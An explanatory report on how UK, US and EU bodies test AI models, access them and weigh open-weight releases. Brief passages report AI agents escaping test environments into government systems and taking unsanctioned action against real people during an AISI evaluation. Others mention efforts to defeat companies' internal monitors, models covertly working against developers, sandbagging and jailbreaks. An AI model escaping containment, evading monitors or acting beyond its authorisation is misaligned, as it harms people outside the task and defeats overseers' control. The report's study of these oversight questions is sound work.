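# How governments evaluate AI models and advise on model openness: the UK AI Security Institute, NIST and NTIA

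## What government evaluation bodies do and what an open model is

Government evaluation of AI includes testing advanced models and writing guidance and policy advice. The United Kingdom founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. The United States has a testing centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. The centre was called CAISI from June 2025 and has been called CAISSI since the autumn of 2026. Another agency in the same department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), advises on policy and does no testing. The European Union's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act against companies that supply large models.

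Much of this work depends on whether a model's developer keeps the model on its own servers and sells access to it, or lets anyone download it. This choice determines how an outside tester gets access to the model and whether anyone can still act on a bad result.

### Foundation models and weights

A foundation model is an AI model trained on very broad data, so that it can serve many purposes, such as drafting a letter, fixing a program or explaining a chemistry paper. ChatGPT and Claude both run on foundation models. European law uses the term "general-purpose AI models" for much the same thing. The European Commission described them in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) as models that can perform many different tasks and be built into a wide range of tools.

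American officials have used a narrower term. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the President, takes the term "dual-use foundation model" from a 2023 executive order. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples include helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. The definition covers a model even if its developer has added safeguards against those uses. NTIA acknowledged that the size threshold is a weakness, because many capable open models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and better training methods let small new models match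 large old ones.

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its outputs. When a user types a question, the software turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. During training, the developer's software adjusts the weights, example after example, until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. Training a leading model takes a great deal of money and computing power, but the finished weights are stored in files that are easy to copy.

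An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its code and training data are public. With a closed model, the weights stay with the developer or a licensed host. Outsiders send text in through a website or an API (an application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) and get text back. Claude and ChatGPT are closed, while GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is open-weight. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that users can download, modify and run GLM-5.2 without relying on a commercial provider.

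### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Evaluating a model means giving it tasks under controlled conditions and scoring what it does. The term covers two quite different questions.

A capability test measures what a model can do. A simple example is giving a chatbot a broken spreadsheet formula and checking whether the repaired one gives the right total. A safeguard test measures how well a model's protections prevent harmful use. For instance, a tester could ask the chatbot for a message that would trick a pensioner into giving away her bank password, and see whether it refuses.

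Capability tests and safeguard tests can give very different results for the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must build working attacks on known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The capability test counts how many markers of progress towards a full attack a model reaches. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. CAISI also used ten of the tasks as a safeguard test, which measured how far a model got before it refused or its developer's filters cut it off, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

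Willingness also depends on how the tester asks. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 other requests, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. A single refusal rate therefore means little without the list of requests used to measure it.

Evaluators have to set up capability tests and safeguard tests differently. If a model refuses a task in a capability test, the refusal counts as a failure and hides what the model could have done. CAISI therefore ran its capability tests on versions of the closed American models without system-level safeguards, which are the filters and monitors a developer runs around a model. It ran the safeguard tests on the versions the public gets. Both versions kept the refusals that developers had trained into the models, so the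 capability scores may still be somewhat low on tasks that look dangerous.

Tests of a model's capabilities cannot replace tests of its safeguards, or vice versa. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared models' scores on a standard science benchmark with their resistance to a set of attacks and found hardly any relation. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes this to the fact that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

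### Openness as a spectrum

"Open" and "closed" are the two ends of a range. NTIA distinguished four things that a developer can release or withhold: the weights, the code, the training data, and the documentation. Documentation includes model cards, which describe a model's technical details, intended uses and test performance, and data sheets, which describe how the developer assembled the training data. A developer may release some of these and not others, such as a thorough model card without the weights, or the weights with little information about the data.

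Access can also vary by person and over time. A developer might give the weights only to vetted researchers, or it might stage a release, starting with a small group and widening access as it learns what goes wrong. NTIA noted that serious research on a model's social effects can take anything from weeks to years, so the stages might have to last that long. A developer can also publish weights under a licence that prohibits certain uses, although such terms are hard to enforce. A model's openness can change too, as when a company customises an open base model and sells the result as a closed product.

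*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a range of openness, from models a company keeps for internal use, through hosted and API access, to unrestricted release of weights, data and code. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* also treats deployment as a continuum, and recommends that developers monitor how people use a model at each stage before moving to the next.

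The term "open source" comes from software, where the source code is what a programmer needs to understand and change a program. Someone with an AI model's weights can change the model but learns little about how the developer made it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has concluded that the term does not fully fit AI. AISI reserves "open-source" for models whose weights, code and training data are all freely available, and uses "open-weight" where only the weights are. Many others use "open-source" more loosely. Z.ai applies it to GLM-5.2, and Axios used it for the same model in a headline but wrote "open-weight" in the text. When a company or newspaper announces an open-source model, it is worth checking what can be downloaded.

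Openness comes in degrees, but the one large step is making the weights public. Before that, the developer can still close an account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model from service.

### What follows from releasing weights

One of the three consequences NTIA named is that other people can customise the model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. They can also shrink it by storing its numbers less precisely or cutting parts out, or merge it with another model. All of this takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. The same techniques can remove safeguards, and whoever does so can pass the altered model on. Users of closed models also get round safeguards, through jailbreaks or the developer's own fine-tuning services, but the developer can screen their requests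 and training data. NTIA found that such countermeasures do not work reliably once the weights are released.

The developer also can no longer see what users do, moderate their use or revoke their access. It can take the files down from Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, but people who already have copies can still share them in other ways. The French company Mistral first released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a system that lets users pass files directly to one another and that no single party controls.

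Finally, users can run the model on machines they own or rent from a cloud company. A hospital or a bank can then use the model without sending confidential records to its developer. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers and sent no queries to Z.ai. But the developer also cannot see misuse on a private machine. The largest models usually need commercial data centres, and NTIA thought that legal tools such as takedown requests might be more effective there than against a small model running on somebody's desktop.

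A release of weights is also irreversible for practical purposes, as NTIA, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) all judge. AISI has pointed out that a developer can still halt downloads, which may slow the spread of a harmful model, and offer a safer replacement, which may lead people to stop using the old one sooner.

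The case for testing before release is much stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones. When AISI finds a way round the safeguards of a closed model, it can tell the developer, who can repair the version that everyone uses. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, is dated three weeks after the model's release. By then CAISI could inform the public and warn defenders, but Z.ai could not repair the copies already on other people's machines.

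Openness also has benefits. Public weights let universities and small firms study and build on models they could never afford to train, reduce the market power of a few large companies, and allow outsiders to look for flaws the developer missed. NTIA gave these benefits considerable weight, and in 2024 it advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them for the time being.

### Four kinds of output

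Public bodies in this field produce four kinds of output, which are easy to confuse, partly because a single agency may issue several.

Test results are findings about particular models at a particular time. One example is CAISI's conclusion that GLM-5.2 had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model about six months older. Most evaluations AISI publishes under a model's name are also test results, such as its study of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is a less obvious case because the institute pooled results from more than 30 systems and did not name the individual models.

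Measurement guidance explains how to run a test and passes no judgement on any model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of this sort, for voluntary use, on tests that software runs and scores. A newer draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened to public comment in November 2026, deals with uplift: how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the agency's current term for AI.)

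Policy advice recommends what a government should do. NTIA's 2024 report is the main example. The agency based it on 332 written comments, two public events it held, and existing research, and did not test any models itself. The report's recommendations did not bind the President or any company.

The EU AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the Commission can evaluate such models, demand information from their providers and impose sanctions.

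| Body | What it produces | Kind of output |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Findings on advanced models before and after release, along with testing tools and methods | Mainly test results, some measurement guidance |
| CAISI, now CAISSI (US, inside NIST) | Assessments of American and foreign models, and drafts on how to test | Test results and measurement guidance |
| The rest of NIST (US) | General frameworks for evaluating AI systems, and some grading of models | Mainly measurement guidance, some test results |
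| NTIA (US) | Reports and recommendations to the government | Policy advice |
| EU AI Office | Investigations of providers and demands for corrective action, with supporting guidelines and evaluations | Mainly enforcement |

The line between evaluating models and writing guidance is least clear inside NIST. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, CAISSI leads evaluations of models and helps write guidelines for other evaluators. Other parts of the agency also issue guidance, such as the draft in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and have begun to grade models. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported on a programme that scores models in selected areas on data that NIST provides only for that purpose. A document with NIST's name on it may therefore be an evaluation of one model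 or a proposal about method, and the proposal may still be a draft.

Companies decide for themselves whether to deploy a model, and a test result neither licenses nor bans it. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents AISI's findings as informing policy and helping companies to make "risk-aware deployment decisions".

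## Setting the remit: what each body may do

The remits of AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office differ in whether companies must cooperate, which harms the bodies study, whether they mostly run tests or write standards, and whose models they examine. The British and American governments have renamed their bodies more often than they have changed the bodies' work, so a new name is weak evidence that the remit has changed.

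| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies cooperate? | No | No | Yes, if they supply general-purpose models in the EU |
| Main concerns | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, loss of human control | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign influence | Compliance with the AI Act, including its rules on large-scale risks |
| Testing or standards? | Mostly testing and research | Both | Enforcement, with evaluations to support it |
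| Whose models? | Mostly foreign | American and adversaries' | Any supplier's |

### The American centre and its three names

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, and the Department of Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to help carry it out. Companies worked with the institute voluntarily, but the order required developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the reporting duty. He issued his own order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), the same month.

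The institute outlasted the order that had prompted it. Congress had never formally authorised it, as the news site FedScoop pointed out, so the administration could remake it without a vote. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did so in June 2025, turning it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. That was a fair description of the testing, but Lutnick's statement also made competition with other countries an explicit part of the institute's job.

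CAISI got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order of 29 September that requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The full text, printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, shows that this changes little in law. The new term covers the technologies that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, and agencies need not alter older documents. But the order gave the President's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, so the term's meaning could still change if Congress agrees.

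NIST's current task list for CAISSI has the same six entries as the June 2025 list for CAISI. Apart from the switch from AI to SI, the only real difference is that the new list refers to NIST staff in general instead of the agency's Information Technology Laboratory.

### CAISSI's tasks and means

CAISI works with the rest of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and helps industry develop voluntary standards. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators, and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security. These tests are to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

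It also assesses the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and the state of international competition. It looks for foreign influence and security flaws in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone can trigger later. It coordinates testing with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. It represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and works to ensure American dominance of international standards.

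CAISSI's remit covers only unclassified tests, so tests that draw on secret weapons knowledge fall to other agencies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, also chose the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), rather than CAISSI, to lead the newest federal scheme for seeing models before release. This may affect the centre's standing more than its latest change of name.

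The list is also long for a body with so little money. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for the 2026 fiscal year, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously backed a bill that would put the centre into law, give it $20 million a year and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know what the job would cost. A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would also authorise $100 million a year, according to FedScoop.

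Because no statute established the centre, it has little protection from whichever administration is in office. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's director. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

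### The British institute

Britain's institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team that the government set up in 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park.

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. In the same announcement, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

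Kyle was largely right about the work. Beaumont (2025), the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had moved to a "clearer, more focused remit". Yet his list of the year's achievements includes a benchmark for early signs of self-replication, methods for catching models that play down their abilities, and a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, all of which would have fitted the old name. The clearest changes were the exclusion of bias and the addition of the crime team.

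The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its main work is testing leading systems before release, informing British and allied policymakers, and researching solutions, partly through more than £15 million in grants. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its budget at about £66 million a year, after a £240 million grant in 2025, and DSIT says the institute has over 100 technical staff. Associated Press estimates put the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. An American software trade group, in a statement published by Senator Young's office, said AISI had ten times the centre's funding and staff.

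AISI has no statutory powers, so it cannot make a company hand over or change a model, or stop a release. In January 2026 the government was asked in Parliament what it could do if AISI judged that a model might seriously help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied that AI should be regulated at the point of use, under powers in sectoral laws (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Such laws apply to a hospital or a bank that uses a model, but are poorly suited to a developer about to publish one.

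### Voluntary or compulsory cooperation

AISI has gained a good deal from voluntary cooperation. Narayan, by then AI minister, said in August 2026 that Britain's access to leading models before release was "really, really unique" and that only the United States shared it, according to ITPro's *Reports*. If he was right, AISI was seeing new models earlier than almost any other government could, despite having no legal powers. Companies benefit too. Beaumont reports that AISI's biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic exposed dozens of weaknesses that the developers could then fix. Developers might well show AISI less if it could fine them for what it found.

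But companies and their governments can withdraw their goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note that access returned after 17 days but argue that the institute can no longer take it for granted. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes Narayan as saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

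A British law might not have prevented the interruption. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) acknowledges that most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction. Compulsion works best when companies need access to a government's market, and a company facing a White House request and a conflicting British statute could launch later in Britain.

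Still, the committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The last point is a strong argument for legislation, because better access would not solve it. The committee wants a regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the evidence, and the regulator could demand independent checks, delay deployment or suspend a service. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had also called for a dedicated regulator in July, as MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

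The government has promised a law since 2024, when the Labour Party's manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* recalls that Kyle had earlier spoken of a statutory code requiring companies to share information about their testing. No bill followed, and the IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) noted that the legislative programme of May 2026 did not include one. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and said a backbencher's separate bill to ban superintelligence had little chance of passing.

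In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that he announced plans to amend an existing cybersecurity bill, partly to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. On 18 November the Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. At the start of December the promised bill had not appeared, and Burnham was asking companies to be open with AISI while he sought an international agreement.

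The European Union's AI Office can compel companies to comply. Its enforcement powers, in force since August 2026, include restricting a model's access to the market and fining its provider. The AI Act allows evaluators to request access through an API or to a model's source code, and a company can be fined simply for refusing. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the same office investigates models and enforces the rules, a bad result can lead to a remedy more quickly, but companies also have a reason to be guarded.

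The question is also open in Washington. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access for 30 days before release, and the period could be extended by another 30. They would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The NSA, an intelligence agency, would conduct the reviews, while CAISI's parent department would write the regulations.

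### Safety or security

In this field, "safety" can cover everything from biased hiring software to a model that escapes human control, while "security" usually suggests attacks, weapons and crime. A remit limited to security has practical advantages. Governments already have expertise on weapons and hacking, some of it secret, and testers can often score a task such as breaking into a computer without a political argument about the right answer. People disagree about the right answers on bias and free speech, so a testing body that took them on could lose its support at the next election.

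The drawback is that other harms may have no comparable tester. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

Loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it, fits less clearly within these remits. AISI studies it as a security issue. CAISI does not name it among its three demonstrable risks, but those are only examples. After the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems, it would be hard to deny that the risk is demonstrable.

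NIST's consortium of outside organisations, which started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners, has also dropped the word "safety" from its name. The National reported that the consortium became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium and added innovation and adoption to its goals.

### Testing or standards

A body that tests models learns about them directly and can warn a developer about a flaw, but it needs scarce experts and new access for every model. Writing standards lets a body do more with a small budget, because other people do the testing. However, standards go out of date quickly, and nobody has to follow a voluntary one.

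One agency can both test products and set standards. The Associated Press draws a comparison with American car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. Standards for AI are less developed. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the AP that there is no standard process for testing AI agents in real settings, even for booking a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

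Pending proposals would move both the American and British bodies towards standards. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft Great American AI Act would have the American centre certify private auditors to check whether large developers meet new transparency rules. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set requirements for British firms that test AI, which they say would need a political decision to widen its mandate. In *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 10 Downing Street announced in December 2026 that AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting.

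Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn raised a fair question with the Associated Press about what government testing is for if companies test themselves and also hire outside evaluators. Gottheimer answers that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His argument is convincing for weapons but weaker for ordinary software tasks, where a public body's main advantage is that the developer is not its client.

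### Other institutes and the international network

Other countries have built similar bodies, often with British help. Australia's AI Safety Institute follows the voluntary British model. Japan placed its institute inside an existing technology agency in 2024. France's institute coordinates the work of existing public bodies. Canada's institute also uses the abbreviation CAISI, which can cause confusion in documents from 2025 and 2026.

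An international network connects these bodies. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By the end of 2025 it had its present name, which omits the word "safety". Beaumont presented the change as a commitment to rigorous evidence.

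The network has no power over companies or its own members. It produces shared guidance on methods, such as the list of good practices and open questions on automated tests that it published in February 2026 after a meeting in San Diego. NIST described its part in this work in national terms, saying that CAISI took part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and would keep advocating American interests there.

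### Whether a promoter can judge fairly

CAISI tests American models for dangers and also defends American companies against foreign regulation. It must look for backdoors and malign influence, but only in adversaries' systems. Critics argue that a body with this remit cannot fairly judge American companies or their competitors.

The evidence so far is fairly reassuring for competitors worried about bias. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 included findings in the Chinese model's favour, such as its refusal of most openly malicious requests, which an evaluator trying to discredit the model would have left out. Anyone can also download GLM-5.2 and repeat the tests whose questions are public, which could expose a slanted score.

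Outsiders have no such check on closed American models, especially the versions without filters that CAISI used for its capability tests. Readers have to trust CAISI, which has no statute or permanent director and reportedly has a new informal line to the White House. Being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and money, as some people told the Associated Press, but it would also make an unwelcome finding easier to suppress.

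Defenders of the remit reply that honest testing supports promotion, because customers will not buy systems they distrust. Carson argued in 2025 that innovation and security must go together, and the Commerce Department told the centre to look for weaknesses in American systems as well as foreign ones. The argument is strong when testers find a flaw that a company can quietly repair, but weaker when they find that a profitable model should not be released at all.

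Cavanaugh and Camilleri see AISI as a possible "honest broker", since neither AI superpower created it. Britain also has fewer developers of its own to protect. But AISI depends on the companies it tests, and could lose access to the next model if it wrote a harsh report. The announcement that renamed it also included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. If AISI is biased at all, it is probably biased towards the companies that cooperate with it, whatever their nationality.

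The critics' claim is therefore too strong when applied to scores that others can reproduce. It is much more convincing about the choice of which models to test and which results to publish, because outsiders cannot check unpublished results.

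## Getting access to a model

AISI and CAISI cannot order a company to hand over a model, so what they learn about a closed model depends on what its developer agrees to share. Some testers get little more access than a paying customer, while others get an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. Testers can evaluate an open-weight model without an agreement, but they usually have to wait for its release.

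### Five routes to a model

The table is ordered roughly from the shallowest access to the deepest. Downloaded weights do not quite fit this order because they give a tester more control over the model than any other route but less information about how the developer made it.

| Route | Questions it can answer | Questions it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | What can an ordinary user get from the model today? | What could it do without refusals and filters? |
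| Early access | What is coming, and what should the developer fix first? | Will the released version behave the same way? |
| Safeguards reduced or removed | How much dangerous ability does the model have? | How easily could the public reach that ability? |
| Internals | How did training shape the model, and does the developer's own monitoring work? | What will people do with the model after release? |
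| Downloaded weights | What could anyone with enough computing power make the model do? | What data went into it, and what protections surround the developer's hosted version? |

Anyone can test a model through its public service. But the developer can see the questions, and can change the model or its filters at any time, so another tester may get a different result a month later.

Early access lets a tester report a flaw while the developer can still fix it. In late 2024, AISI and the US AI Safety Institute jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Even with early access, a model's refusals can hide what it is able to do. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they do not always do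 so.

Access to internals covers material that companies normally keep private. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to open some of its systems to four private evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. An outsider who can only send questions to a model could not judge the safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, OpenAI and five other companies had promised independent checks of their controls in a September accord with President Trump, which created no legal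 duty.

Government testers have also had some access of this kind. An AISI team has tried to defeat the monitors that leading AI companies run internally.

A tester who has downloaded a model's weights can retrain the model, remove its refusals and repeat a test as often as the budget allows. The developer cannot watch the test or stop it.

### The American testing agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after public release. It would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*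 (2026) identified two limits: the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they left out other leading developers.

CAISI partly closed the second gap on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements, so Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* slightly overstated the coverage in concluding that every major American laboratory now took part.

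By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. The voluntary system therefore produces regular work, but the total is not limited to pre-deployment tests, because the agreements also cover assessments after release. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations came before release. The total also doesn't show how long CAISI had with each model or which version it received.

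The 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments. This matters most for weapons, because a tester judging a model's advice on a nuclear device has to know the correct answer, which is often secret. CAISI's own tests are unclassified, and it depends on other agencies for much of that knowledge.

CAISI works with other federal agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the US AI Safety Institute founded in November 2024 and chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten national laboratories; Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The taskforce covers subjects including nuclear, chemical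 and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. Members develop test methods and assess risks together, and they carry out red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Officials from across the government may also join CAISI's evaluations of particular models.

### AISI's agreements

Britain's AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing, about half a year before the first American agreements. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. In December 2025 it signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, expanding an existing partnership. It also announced a partnership with Microsoft, on the same day as CAISI did, that covers tests of safeguards and high-risk capabilities, and research on how society can withstand misuse of AI.

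In April 2024, the British and American institutes also agreed to test models jointly, exchange staff and findings, and share access to models. In principle, each government can then get access to a model through the other without a separate negotiation, although the developer's terms may still prevent this.

AISI seems to have used its access more effectively than CAISI has. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and those that Anthropic published with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI. Developers choose what to credit, so this is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, but it does suggest that AISI's findings reach the engineers who can act on them.

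### The review under Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up another way for developers to show the government a model before release. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead this review, and NIST has a consulting role.

The review applies to a "covered frontier model". The White House order tells the agencies to build classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model counts as covered. The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. It may have no other way to find out, because the threshold is also classified and officials share it only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

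Earlier American policy used a threshold of 10²⁶ mathematical operations during training, which developers could calculate themselves. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wants the government to publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, so that developers can again predict whether a model will be reviewed. But she accepts that computing power is a crude measure, since relatively cheap further training can greatly change what a model can do. Testing for the dangerous ability itself makes more sense, provided that the tests cover the right dangers. The order mentions only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The framework that officials later wrote seems broader and vaguer. Axios' *Scoop* on its contents reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and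 national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase.

If a model qualifies, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The public may get the model later than those partners, though news reports often describe the period simply as 30 days before release. The length was a compromise between a May draft that allowed up to 90 days and some in the industry who wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

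The government must meet conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and non-disclosure. Axios reported that the government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could access them and log everyone who did. These precautions are reasonable because a collection of unreleased models and notes on their weaknesses would attract spies, a risk the Congressional Research Service also raised.

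Testers also have to contain the models. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI published an account and has since changed its test security. A developer might reasonably ask about such precautions before handing over a version of its model without safeguards.

The government and the developer then choose the trusted partners together. These organisations get the model early, mainly so that operators of critical infrastructure can find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. By August 2026 roughly 100 organisations had early access to models, and De Mooy complained that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. The criteria matter because early access gives an organisation a commercial lead over its competitors as well as time to fix its software.

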